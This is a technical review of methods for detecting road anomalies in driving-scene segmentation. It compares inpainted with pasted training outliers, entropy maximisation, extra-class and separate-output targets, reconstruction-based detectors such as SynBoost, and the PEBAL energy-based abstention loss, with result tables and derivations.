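To compare inpainting with pasting, de Jorge and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning images for three detectors that normally train on pasted COCO objects. They kept the original code, default settings and number of training iterations. The detectors are RPL, which adds a trainable module to a frozen segmentation network, and Mask2Anomaly and RbA, which are mask-based networks. The values below are AUPRC in percent.

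| Detector | Fine-tuning data | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track | *SegmentMeIfYouCan* obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 36.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted COCO objects | 64.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Inpainted COCO classes | 73.0 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| RPL | None | 1.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| RPL | Pasted COCO objects | 58.4 | 78.3 | 94.3 |
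| RPL | Inpainted COCO classes | 69.2 | 68.0 | 92.3 |
| RbA | None | 61.0 | 86.9 | 95.9 |
| RbA | Pasted COCO objects | 70.9 | 91.1 | 98.2 |
| RbA | Inpainted COCO classes | 78.9 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

On Lost and Found, where the roads resemble those in Cityscapes, inpainting gave an AUPRC 8 to 11 points higher than pasting. FPR95 fell from 13.1 to 9.2 for Mask2Anomaly, from 3.2 to 1.6 for RPL and from 8.7 to 3.3 for RbA. Inpainting from the list of 25 objects also gave better results than pasting, with an AUPRC of 68.8 for Mask2Anomaly, 74.2 for RPL and 76.7 for RbA. Ordinary segmentation was almost unchanged, with mIoU differing by no more than 0.02 points between pasted and inpainted COCO classes.

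The baselines de Jorge and colleagues used look weak, which may inflate the gain from inpainting. *ClimaOoD* lists an AP of 70.6 for the original RPL and 78.3 for the original RbA on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, about what de Jorge and colleagues reached only with inpainting. Differences in the training or evaluation set-up may explain the discrepancy. Their comparison still shows that inpainted images worked better than pasted objects under the same conditions, but it does not show that inpainting beats the best results from pasted objects.

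All three detectors lost AUPRC on the anomaly track, which contains web photographs of animals, unusual vehicles and other foreign objects. The loss was about 2 points for RbA, 3 for Mask2Anomaly and 10 for RPL. RPL's FPR95 rose from 18.1 to 46.8, worse than the 39.6 it had without fine-tuning.

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that domain shift may be one reason, because realistic anomalies help less when the whole image looks unlike Cityscapes. But domain shift alone doesn't explain RPL's loss. RPL kept an AUPRC of 78.2 with the list of 25 objects, which used the same generator and street images, so either the choice of objects or chance must have played a part. Twelve of the 25 objects are animals, compared with 10 of the 80 COCO classes. This may have helped on a track with many animals, but de Jorge and colleagues did not test it.

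The result could be due to chance. Mask2Anomaly's score of 94.7 with pasted objects is well above the 88.7 that *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists for it on the track's 100 hidden test images, so the comparison may rest on the 10 public validation images. With so few images, one or two could move the score by several points. De Jorge and colleagues also do not report how much the scores vary over repeated runs.

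Inpainting changes an object's appearance, size and position all at once, but a separate experiment by de Jorge and colleagues comes closer to showing what the surroundings contribute. They added six animal classes to Cityscapes, trained networks to identify them, and tested the networks on real animals from the Pascal dataset. In one version, Stable Diffusion painted each animal into the street. In two others, it generated a separate picture of the animal, which they stitched into the street either whole or cropped. Segmenter, a transformer network, reached an mIoU of 92.4 on the real animals after training on the inpainted ones, compared with 82.0 and 76.0 for the stitched versions. Training on real Pascal images gave 94.8.

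All three versions used the same generator, so the surroundings probably matter, although the stitched animals also had less realistic sizes and positions. The choice of network made a larger difference. DeepLabV3+, an older convolutional network, reached 30.4 with the inpainted animals but 80.6 with real ones. De Jorge and colleagues suspect that networks with more transferable features overfit less to the patterns of generated images. They also note that DeepLabV3+ was pretrained on a smaller dataset.

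The POC test sets help separate the difficulty of the object from that of the road, because the same 25 kinds of object appear in each. RPL's AUPRC fell with distance from the training domain, and fell less after training on inpainted objects:

| RPL fine-tuning data | Cityscapes | Indian roads | Fog, rain, snow and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted COCO objects | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| Inpainted COCO classes | 94.3 | 90.0 | 81.2 |

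Some of the advantage on these sets may come from familiarity with the generator's output. The decline from left to right occurred because normal pixels, such as those of a night sky, scored higher in unfamiliar conditions, while anomalous pixels scored high everywhere. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that a fair test of anomaly detection should avoid domain shift, because vehicles will operate in areas that the training data cover well.

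### Generating the weather as well

*ClimaOoD* (Yuxing Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats bad weather and unfamiliar roads as part of the problem. Its system, ClimaDrive, generates the street as well as the anomaly. Stable Diffusion paints the street from a label map and a prompt that combines an automatic caption with the weather, type of scene and time of day. An additional network, ControlNet, feeds the map into Stable Diffusion so that roads and buildings stay in place when the weather changes.

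A module called AnomPlacer decides where the anomalies go. It takes the drivable area from the map, samples 64 boxes and sets the height of each to

$$h_i = \frac{H}{y_i}$$

where $H$ is the height of the image and $y_i$ the vertical position of the box. The width grows in proportion to the height. A detection network learns to predict boxes like these, and an inpainting model fills the predicted boxes, guided by the object's name and a description of the scene, such as a tunnel in daytime rain. A segmenter then outlines each object, and a further step smooths the outline.

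ClimaDrive's formula makes nearer boxes taller only if $y_i$ counts upwards from the bottom of the image. Even then, it differs from the flat-road geometry of Lis and colleagues, where size is proportional to the distance below the horizon. In an image 1,024 pixels high with the horizon halfway up, the formula doubles a box's height when the box moves from 200 to 100 pixels above the bottom edge. Flat-road geometry would multiply it by 412/312, or about 1.3. The formula correctly makes nearer boxes larger, but it exaggerates the change in size close to the car.

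Removing this perspective rule made the generated images less similar to real anomaly photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more similar, rose from 175.2 to 190.2. Liu and colleagues did not measure how removing the rule affects a trained detector.

The resulting training set, called ClimaOoD like the paper, has 10,230 images with 93 kinds of anomaly. It covers clear weather, cloud, rain, fog, snow and night in six settings, from city streets to tunnels and petrol stations. Liu and colleagues trained four detectors on it, including UNO, which adds an outlier class to the inlier classes. The table gives AP in percent for the original detector and after training on ClimaOoD.

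| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.27 → 81.32 | 88.62 → 90.47 | 89.39 → 91.26 | 98.40 → 97.95 |
| RPL | 70.62 → 75.89 | 71.60 → 78.93 | 88.53 → 91.08 | 96.71 → 97.54 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.46 → 74.15 | 80.05 → 83.67 | 95.49 → 94.96 | 92.83 → 95.26 |
| UNO | 74.49 → 80.12 | 87.21 → 89.76 | 90.28 → 92.04 | 80.09 → 84.37 |

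AP improved in 14 of the 16 cases. The average gain in the table is 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3.25 that Liu and colleagues report. RPL gained 2.6 points on the anomaly track, where inpainting COCO classes on Cityscapes backgrounds had lowered its score by 10, so more varied streets may help.

RPL's "original" AP and FPR95 on Lost and Found and Road Anomaly are within 0.01 points of the published results that Xia and colleagues list, so they may be published scores rather than new runs under the same conditions. If so, differences in training other than the new data could account for part of the gain.

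In an ablation, Liu and colleagues compare three training sets that they describe as equal in size. The first mixes copy-paste and text-to-image data, the second contains only ClimaOoD's clear city streets, and the third covers all of ClimaOoD's weather and settings. Across the three sets, AP on the anomaly track rose from 89.39 to 90.15 to 91.26 for RbA, and from 88.53 to 89.77 to 91.08 for RPL. More than half of each detector's total gain came with the additional weather and settings.

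However, the scores for the mixed set are identical to the "original" scores in the main comparison, so the ablation doesn't resolve the doubt about the baseline. Comparing the two ClimaOoD sets with each other is safer. On the obstacle track, more variety raised RPL's AP from 96.93 to 97.54 but lowered RbA's from 98.27 to 97.95. Liu and colleagues attribute such variations to the small size of the obstacles, which differ from their synthetic ones.

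To test bad weather, they selected 1,200 of their generated images by hand and ran the four detectors as published. They report that average FPR95 rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather. These figures don't match their detailed results, where FPR95 averaged over the four detectors and six settings is 14.5% in clear weather and 15.4% in adverse weather, and AP falls by about 1.5 points. The setting matters more than the weather. For example, RbA's FPR95 in clear conditions is 20.8% on residential streets and 35.0% in tunnels.

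Real bad weather may be much harder for detectors than generated bad weather. On photographs from the internet, Xia and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 65.4 for RPL in clear weather and 49.7 in adverse weather. This drop is far larger than on generated images, though the two groups of photographs also show different roads and objects. ClimaOoD's test images come from its training set, so a detector trained on all 10,230 images would be tested on images it was trained on. This does not affect the published detectors.

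### Compute, label errors and prompts

Pasted objects can also be made more realistic by restyling them. Zhang and colleagues did this and gained more AP on Lost and Found than POC gained over pasting, though they used a different detector and mostly started from lower baselines. Comparing pasting, restyling and inpainting under equal training budgets would show how much each step adds, but no such comparison seems to have appeared for road anomalies in 2026. When Xia and colleagues added diffusion-made objects to COCO cut-outs, RPL's AUPRC on Lost and Found rose from 66.7 to 71.0, but their baseline repeats a published score. Li and colleagues tested inpainted data for traffic signs in 2026. Detection AP on rare signs was 1.23 to 7.40 times as high as with real data alone, and the gain was largest when only 10% of the real data was available.

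Pasting only copies pixels, so a training program can make a new composite at every step. Diffusion needs many passes through a large network for each object, so researchers usually generate a fixed set of images in advance. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion. The largest, SDXL, came closest to real anomaly images, with an FID of 164.8, but needed 410 billion operations by their count. They chose Stable Diffusion 2, which had an FID of 175.2 and needed 240 billion. They did not train detectors on the output of each version, so it is unknown whether SDXL's images would have improved detection.

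A larger model is not always more accurate either. The traffic-sign model of Li and colleagues has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1 Fill, and runs in a fourteenth of the time. It reproduced the text on a sign exactly in 91.1% of cases, compared with 44.2% for FLUX.1 Fill. It does this by using the official drawing of each sign as a guide to shape and colour, but there is no such drawing for obstacles like a wild boar or a torn mattress.

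People drew COCO's outlines, but inpainting relies on the generator to follow the prompt and on the segmenter to outline the result. The generator may leave the road empty or redraw the object it was supposed to replace. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, the generator redrew 1,307 of 9,952 cars as cars, which would have entered the training data as anomalies without a check. POC reduces this risk by painting on the road instead of over known objects. But if GSAM misses part of an object, those pixels keep the label "road" and the detector learns to ignore them. Rejecting every image in which GSAM finds nothing probably also removes some of the strangest objects, leaving a training set of things that an existing model already recognises.

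Inpainting also requires choosing which objects to name. On the POC test sets, RPL did not consistently score higher when trained on the same 25 objects used in testing than when trained on the COCO list. Training on the test objects gave a lower AUPRC on Cityscapes (93.2 against 94.3) and on Indian roads (85.8 against 90.0), but a higher one in fog, rain, snow and night (85.7 against 81.2). De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the COCO list's greater variety may compensate for its mismatch with the test objects. On the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track, the choice of list changed RPL's AUPRC by 10 points, about as much as switching from pasting to inpainting did on Lost and Found.

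## Basic ways to train on pasted anomalies

Training on a street image with a pasted object, such as a dog, requires a loss that defines the correct output for the object's pixels. Early detectors used one of four targets: equal probabilities for all known classes, an extra class for anomalies, a low score for every known class, or a high value from an additional output. Another early approach left the segmentation network unchanged and trained a second network to compare the image with a reconstruction of it.

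The table below applies the four targets to the pixel from the earlier three-class example, which has logits of 2 for road, 5 for person and 1 for car. The pixel now belongs to the pasted dog. In the table, $q$ is the number of known classes, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and $o$ is the anomaly probability from the additional output. The push is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, so a negative value means training lowers the logit.

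| Target | Loss on an anomalous pixel | Push on road, person, car | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform probabilities | $-\frac{1}{q}\sum_c \log p_c$ | +0.29, −0.60, +0.32 | Entropy, or one minus the largest probability |
| Extra class, with a logit of 0 at first | $-\log p_{q+1}$ | −0.05, −0.93, −0.02 | Extra logit compared with the largest known logit |
| One sigmoid per class | $-\sum_c \log(1-\sigma(z_c))$ | −0.88, −0.99, −0.73 | One minus the largest sigmoid |
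| Separate output | $-\log o$ | None | $o$ |

Under the uniform target, the pushes add up to zero apart from rounding, so the logits become more equal but their average stays the same. If training could change these three logits directly, each would end at 2.67, and free energy would rise only from −5.07 to −3.77. The sigmoid loss lowers all three logits, so it also lowers their overall level, which does not affect the softmax output. PEBAL's energy-based loss also acts on that level. In a real network, training changes the logits through weights that all pixels share, so the results are less exact.

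### Maximising entropy

The method that Chan and colleagues call entropy maximization uses the uniform target. It applies the outlier-exposure objective of Hendrycks and colleagues to every pixel, with weights that add up to one:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{in}[-\log p_y] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{out}\Big[-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{c=1}^{q}\log p_c\Big]$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The second term never falls below $\log q$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function, its average over the class probabilities is at least its value at their average, which is $1/q$:

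$$-\frac{1}{q}\sum_c \log p_c \;\ge\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{q}\sum_c p_c\Big) = \log q$$

The two sides are equal only when every class has probability $1/q$. The entropy $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ reaches its maximum at the same point, which is also $\log q$, or $\log 19 = 2.94$ with 19 classes. Chan and colleagues divide the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

They started from a DeepLabv3+ network that Nvidia had trained on Cityscapes and continued for four epochs with a loss weight $\lambda$ of 0.9 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Street images outnumbered COCO photographs by ten to one, so this weight roughly balances the two. If every image counts equally before weighting, the street images contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the photographs 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The weaker DualGCNNet worked best with a weight of 0.25, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 11 epochs.

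On Lost and Found, AP rose from 46% to 76% and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. Monte Carlo dropout, the best untrained alternative on this network, reached an AP of 55% and an FPR95 of 21%. It runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. DualGCNNet improved less, with AP rising from 36% to 51% and FPR95 falling from 30% to 12%. On 30 Fishyscapes images with pasted objects, the AP of DeepLabv3+ rose from 28% to 81%.

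Training moved the network's scores towards the target. On Lost and Found, the median normalised entropy of anomalous pixels rose from 0.29 to 0.59, while that of normal pixels fell from 0.02 to 0.01. An entropy of 0.59 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 6 of the 19 classes. On the pasted Fishyscapes objects, the median reached 0.87, equivalent to about 13 classes. The network had trained on whole COCO photographs, so it could not have learned to find pasted edges from them. The median may be higher on Fishyscapes because its pasted objects look more like those in COCO than the crates and car parts in Lost and Found do.

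Entropy also affects which normal pixels the detector flags. A pixel split evenly between two classes has an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.69$, or 0.24 after normalisation. Chan and colleagues found that flagging pixels above a threshold of 0.3 or more changed mIoU by less than one percentage point, whereas a threshold of 0.2 lowered it by 3 points after their training and 5 before it. Pixels on the border between two familiar classes may account for part of that loss, since an even split scores above 0.2 but below 0.3.

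### The four targets compared

Bevandić and colleagues compared all four targets using the same DenseNet-169 backbone, Vistas street images and foreign content from ImageNet. They again tested on WildDash scenes, measuring AP with pasted animals and mIoU without them.

| Training | AP, pasted animals | mIoU | Loss in mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax confidence | 6.01 | 49.07 | – |
| Extra class | 33.59 | 45.60 | 3.47 |
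| One sigmoid per class | 57.31 | 42.72 | 6.35 |
| Uniform target | 41.72 | 46.69 | 2.38 |
| Separate output | 46.83 | 47.37 | 1.70 |

All four raised AP at least fivefold, while Monte Carlo dropout without outliers reached only 13.18. The training target determines how much ordinary segmentation worsens. The sigmoids gave the highest AP and the largest loss in mIoU. Bevandić and colleagues attribute that loss to the lack of competition between classes. Unlike a softmax, separate sigmoids can give both "car" and "truck" a high value on the same pixel.

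The separate output damaged segmentation least. It uses the same features as the class output but has its own loss, with a weight of 0.2. When its anomaly probability exceeds a threshold, the combined system replaces the class label with "anomaly". Foreign pixels can still influence the class output through the shared features, which may explain the remaining drop of 1.70 points.

With a uniform target, a single output has to represent both foreign objects and uncertainty between familiar classes. A pixel on the edge of the road may have a probability of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for sidewalk. Bevandić and colleagues use one minus the largest probability as the score, so this pixel scores 0.5. A pixel on a foreign object gets the same score if training has lowered the probability of "person" to 0.5 and spread the rest evenly over the other 18 classes. The group observed many false alarms at class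 borders for this reason. Entropy would separate the two cases better, since it is 0.69 for the border pixel and 2.14 for the foreign object. The separate output avoids the problem because its training labels mark border pixels in street images as familiar.

Wrong labels in the foreign images can harm training with the extra class. Suppose an ImageNet photograph contains a cab, and the network gives its pixels a probability of 0.95 for "car". Training on the label "anomaly" then lowers the car logit with a gradient of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, and changes the weights that recognise real cars. Bevandić and colleagues gave the extra class a loss weight of only 0.05, mainly because foreign pixels outnumbered those of any single known class.

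The uniform target has nearly the same weakness, since its push on the cab's car logit is 0.95 − 1/19 = 0.90. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain the whole difference between the two designs. The extra class also has to give a high logit to everything foreign, from forklifts to dogs, and Bevandić and colleagues found that it produced more false alarms than the other designs. An extra class can even be worse than no outlier training if its examples cover too narrow a range. In tests on the road area of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* lists an AP of 4.7 for an extra class based on the Cityscapes void regions, compared with 27.5 for plain softmax entropy.

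The ranking of the four designs is uncertain. The separate output's AP ranged from 36.88 to 56.18 when only the backbone changed. The highest AP came with ResNet-50, where the mIoU was 41.65, and this combination is close to the result for the sigmoids. Some of the sigmoids' lead may therefore come from a different balance between the two tasks. The comparison also uses only one loss weight per design and does not report how much AP on the animals varies across repeated training runs.

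The ranking of the two most balanced designs reversed on the WildDash benchmark, where street scenes contain no foreign objects. The uniform target had an overall mIoU of 42.7, and the separate output had 41.8. Lens distortion reduced mIoU by 7% for the uniform target and by 22% for the separate output, which tended to mark whole distorted images as foreign. Overexposure had a similar effect, with losses of 24% and 35%, but the uniform target lost more in underexposed images.

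### Comparing the image with a reconstruction

All four designs change the network that segments the street, whereas *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) leaves it unchanged and adds two more networks. The first is a generator that paints a street image from the predicted label map. If the segmentation network labels a crate "road", the generator paints asphalt in its place. The second, a discrepancy network, compares the painted image with the original and marks the crate. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because the labels don't specify the colour of a car or the texture of the asphalt, so the images differ even where the labels are correct.

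The discrepancy network's training examples of important differences come from false labels instead of pasted objects. The method takes a correct Cityscapes label map, changes the class of randomly chosen objects and passes the altered map to the generator. If a car is relabelled as a person, the generated image shows a person where the original shows a car, and the network learns to mark that region. This training does not always transfer to real anomalies. For example, the network missed an animal that the segmentation network had labelled "person".

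Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) extended this approach as SynBoost in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*. They point out that false labels imitate only one kind of segmentation failure, in which a whole object gets a single wrong class. A segmentation network may also divide a dog into patches of person, vegetation and terrain, or merge a box with the road. The generator handles a patchwork of labels poorly, but the segmentation network is usually uncertain there. SynBoost therefore gives its comparison network two maps of softmax uncertainty and one map of differences in visual features, along with both images and the label map. The final score is a weighted average of these three maps and the comparison network's output.

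SynBoost also trains on the void regions of Cityscapes, which it labels as anomalies. In an ablation on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, adding this data raised AP from 15 to 39, and the uncertainty maps raised it to 58. Averaging the scores lowered AP slightly, to 55, but reduced FPR95 from 66 to 40. In the entropy experiments of Chan and colleagues, by contrast, training on void regions made detection worse. The difference may arise because SynBoost uses these regions to teach a comparison between two images, while entropy maximisation uses them to change the segmentation network's own predictions.

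On the hidden Fishyscapes tests, SynBoost had an AP of 43.22 on the real objects of Lost and Found and 72.59 on the pasted objects of Static. The separate output of Bevandić and colleagues did worse on the real objects (30.92) but better on the pasted ones (84.02). Training on pasted patches may have helped it on Static. The Cityscapes mIoU was 83.5 for SynBoost, whose segmentation network needs no retraining, and 77.3 for the separate output. But the two systems use different segmentation networks, so outlier training does not explain the whole gap.

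*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* reconstructs the road from its surroundings instead of from a label map. Its inpainting model fills patches of 200 by 200 pixels using the wider area around them, which tends to remove any object inside. The model can recreate an object that extends beyond the patch, so neighbouring patches overlap by 70% and the method averages their results at each pixel, giving most weight to patches centred near it. A discrepancy network then compares the inpainted image with the original. To train this network, the method pastes Cityscapes objects onto the road and erases them in the same way.

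An ablation shows what each part adds. The daylight and snowfall images come from the researchers' own photographs of real road obstacles. All values are average precision (AP).

| Variant | Daylight | Snowfall | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 55.3 | 87.0 |
| Image painted from labels instead of erased road | 69.9 | 53.9 | 75.6 |
| Original image in both inputs, no erasing | 81.9 | 31.7 | 84.8 |
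| Direct colour difference, no discrepancy network | 15.3 | 28.8 | 21.1 |

In good weather, most of the network's ability to detect obstacles comes from training on pasted objects. It loses only 2 to 3 points when it has no reconstruction to compare with the image. A reconstruction from labels is worse than none, probably because the generator gives every road the texture of those in Cityscapes. In snow, erasing adds almost 24 points, but that result comes from 55 frames of one snowfall. Training without the method's added image noise raised AP on those frames to 65.7 but lowered it to 77.7 in daylight.

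The separate output did much worse on the snow frames. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* tested a version trained on patches of random size and reported an AP of 70.8 in daylight and 0.7 in snow. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Bevandić and colleagues, describes models of this kind, with patches that cover 0.1% to 10% of the street image.

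The erasing method examines only the area that a segmentation network has labelled drivable, so that network's mistakes affect its results. On the Lost and Found test images, its FPR95 was 99.1 with predicted road areas and 1.0 with correct ones. In one example, the segmentation network assigned an obstacle beside a car's shadow to the background, so the detector never examined it. The researchers argue that a car would not plan a path through such an area anyway, but this holds only if the planner relies on the same prediction.

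JSR-Net, introduced in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs only the road surface. It passes the image through a small bottleneck, a layer with too little capacity to store arbitrary content, and learns to rebuild the road from the result. Parts it reconstructs badly are likely to be anomalies, and the method combines the reconstruction error with the ordinary segmentation. According to Lis and colleagues, it trains on images with random polygons placed on the road, either copied from the street scene or filled with a random colour.

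Their later comparison puts the reconstruction methods beside entropy maximisation on real obstacles:

| Method | F1, RoadObstacle21 | AUPRC, RoadObstacle21 | F1, Lost and Found | AUPRC, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation | 48.5 | 85.1 | 49.9 | 77.9 |
| SynBoost | 37.6 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 81.7 |
| Erasing the road | 36.0 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 82.9 |
| JSR-Net | 11.0 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 74.2 |

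SynBoost and the erasing method rank pixels slightly better on Lost and Found, where the streets resemble Cityscapes. On the more varied roads of RoadObstacle21, entropy maximisation is clearly ahead by both measures. Lis and colleagues dropped reconstruction from their perspective-aware detector. Even with no scale map and random placement, this single network had an AUPRC of 73.3 on RoadObstacle21, compared with 54.1 for the erasing method. Both train on objects cut from Cityscapes, but the newer detector also has a stronger backbone, so dropping reconstruction may not be the only reason for the difference.

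### Run time and later use

Entropy maximisation adds almost nothing to the run time, because the system computes the score from probabilities that it already has. A separate output adds a small part to the same network. Reconstruction requires further networks to run one after another. Di Biase and colleagues measured the run time of each part of SynBoost in milliseconds on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card:

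| Part | Full version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1,256 | 47 |
| Painting the image | 192 | 62 |
| Feature differences | 13 | 13 |
| Comparison network | 53 | 53 |
| Total | 1,514 | 175 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres while the full version processes one image, and 2.4 metres while the light version does. Most of the full version's delay comes from its slow segmentation network. In the light version, the three additional steps take 128 milliseconds, almost three times as long as the segmentation. The faster networks also reduced AP on the Lost and Found validation set from 55.1 to 36.0 and mIoU on Cityscapes from 83.5 to 70.6. The erasing method is probably slow too, since an overlap of 70% in both directions means painting each road pixel about eleven times.

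A newer graphics card would shorten all these times, but *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still says that SynBoost, JSR-Net and similar methods require a lot of computation and are less suitable for real-time use. In *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (2023), Vojíř and Matas continued the approach with a bottleneck that can represent more varied roads. Their method also checks whether a suspicious region resembles normal parts of the same image.

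Several of the simpler designs are still used in modified form. The four detectors in the 2025 *ClimaOoD* experiments included UNO, which has an extra class, and RPL, whose frozen segmentation network avoids the damage that Bevandić and colleagues saw in the shared features. They also included RbA ("rejected by all"), which applies the reasoning behind the sigmoids to a mask-based network, treating a pixel as anomalous when no known class accepts it. None of the four was a reconstruction method or used entropy maximisation in its original form, but four detectors are too few to show that either has fallen out of use.

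## Energy-based abstention: how PEBAL works

PEBAL (pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning) trains a network on pasted objects by both adding an extra class for anomalies and lowering the logits of the known classes wherever an object covers the street. Abstention means assigning a pixel to the extra class instead of a known one, and energy means free energy. Tian and colleagues released the method as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at ECCV in 2022.

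For each pixel, the loss has three parts:

$$\ell = \ell_{abstain} + \lambda\,\ell_{energy} + \ell_{reg}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for Fishyscapes and 0.01 for the Lost and Found test set. The training images are ordinary Cityscapes scenes and AnomalyMix composites.

### A loss borrowed from betting

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derived the abstention loss from a horse race. A gambler splits a stake over $m$ horses and may hold part of it back. The winning horse pays $o$ times the money placed on it, while the money held back keeps its value. In a classifier, the horses are the classes and the shares of the stake are softmax probabilities over $m+1$ outputs. The share held back is $r$, the probability of the extra output. If the correct class is $y$, the gambler ends the race with $o\,p_y + r$, and the loss is

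$$-\log(o\,p_y + r)$$

A classifier that is sure of the class does best by betting everything on it. Whether an unsure classifier should hold back depends on the payoff. With three classes and a payoff of 2, an even split returns two thirds of the stake whichever class wins, so it is better to keep the whole stake. With a payoff of 4, it returns four thirds, so holding back is never better. In *Deep Gamblers*, Liu and colleagues prove that the extra output is useful only if $1 < o < m$, where $o$ is the payoff and $m$ is the number of classes.

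"Deep Gamblers" introduced the loss for classifiers that reject images they would probably get wrong, and trained them without outliers. In a toy test, a network trained with this loss on two overlapping clusters of points also rejected a third, unseen cluster much earlier than an entropy score did.

PEBAL divides the extra probability by a penalty $a$ instead of multiplying the class probability by a payoff:

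$$\ell_{abstain} = -\log\Big(p_y + \frac{r}{a}\Big)$$

If $a$ equals $o$ everywhere, the two losses differ only by the constant $\log o$, so training with either is the same. But PEBAL computes a separate $a$ for each pixel.

The formula in the PEBAL paper has logits where $p_y$ and $r$ should be. It is the same in the preprint and the conference version, and the supplement doesn't repeat it. Tian and colleagues almost certainly meant probabilities. The original loss uses normalised outputs, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) restates it with a softmax over all classes and the abstention output. Raw logits can also be negative, which could leave the logarithm undefined.

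A training log also supports the reading that the loss uses probabilities rather than raw logits. For a 2022 post about PEBAL, the blogger StarTwinkle ran the official code and recorded a "gambler_loss" of 0.465 in the first epoch and 0.257 in the last. A street pixel with a free energy of −12 has a largest logit of at least 9.06, so raw logits would give a loss of about −2.2 or less if the network labels it correctly. Probabilities give a loss of at least zero whenever $a$ is 1 or more, which fits the positive values in the log.

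### Free energy sets the penalty

PEBAL computes free energy from the 19 known classes and leaves out the extra one:

$$E = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{19}\exp(z_c), \qquad a = (-E)^2$$

If one class's logit is much larger than the others, $E$ is close to minus that logit. A street pixel that clearly fits its class might have an energy of −14 and a penalty of 196, so assigning probability to the extra class barely reduces the pixel's loss. On a foreign object, the energy should be closer to zero and the penalty smaller. Tian and colleagues argue that a single penalty for the whole training set cannot suit both large, nearby objects and small, distant ones, or both the middle of an object and its edges.

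These penalties are mostly outside the range that makes abstention useful in *Deep Gamblers*. The penalty $a$ exceeds the number of classes, 19, whenever $E$ is below −4.36. Abstaining then raises the expected loss for any pixel that certainly belongs to a known class, even if the network's prediction is split evenly among those classes. The *Deep Gamblers* loss lets the network assign hard but familiar examples to the extra class. PEBAL largely prevents this for street pixels, so the network has to learn the extra class from pasted objects.

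On a pasted pixel, the correct label is the extra class itself. Then $p_y$ equals $r$, and the formula becomes

$$\ell_{abstain} = -\log r - \log\Big(1+\frac{1}{a}\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy for the extra class. The second makes the loss slightly smaller as $a$ falls, which favours a higher energy only while the energy is negative. At $E = 0$ the penalty is zero and the loss is undefined, and above zero the penalty rises again.

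### The energy margins

The energy loss separates street pixels from pasted ones with two squared hinge losses. A hinge loss is zero on the correct side of a margin and grows on the other side:

$$\ell_{energy} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\,E - m_{in})^2 & \text{on street pixels}\\ \max(0,\,m_{out} - E)^2 & \text{on pasted pixels}\end{cases}$$

The margins are $m_{in} = -12$ and $m_{out} = -6$. In the paper, the second sum runs over every pixel of a composite, but it should include only the pasted ones, since it would otherwise raise the energy of the road around them. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) gives the outlier hinge with the opposite sign, which would penalise high energy on anomalies. The pytorch-ood library uses the sign shown here (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*).

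| Pixel | Free energy | Energy loss before weighting | Penalty $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street pixel | −14 | 0 | 196 |
| Difficult street pixel | −9 | 9 | 81 |
| Pasted pixel early in training | −8 | 4 | 64 |
| Same pasted pixel later | −5 | 0 | 25 |

The pasted pixel shows how the energy loss and the extra class interact. Suppose that the extra class has a probability of 0.30 when the energy is −8. This corresponds to an extra logit of 7.15, because

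$$r = \frac{\exp(z_{20})}{\exp(z_{20}) + \exp(-E)}$$

If training raises the energy to −5 and leaves the extra logit unchanged, $r$ rises to 0.90 and the abstention loss falls from 1.19 to 0.07. Adding 3 to the extra logit while the energy stays at −8 would raise $r$ by the same amount. With abstention training alone, the model could therefore learn to recognise the pasted object without changing the object's free energy, the score PEBAL uses at test time. The energy loss prevents this by requiring the known logits to fall.

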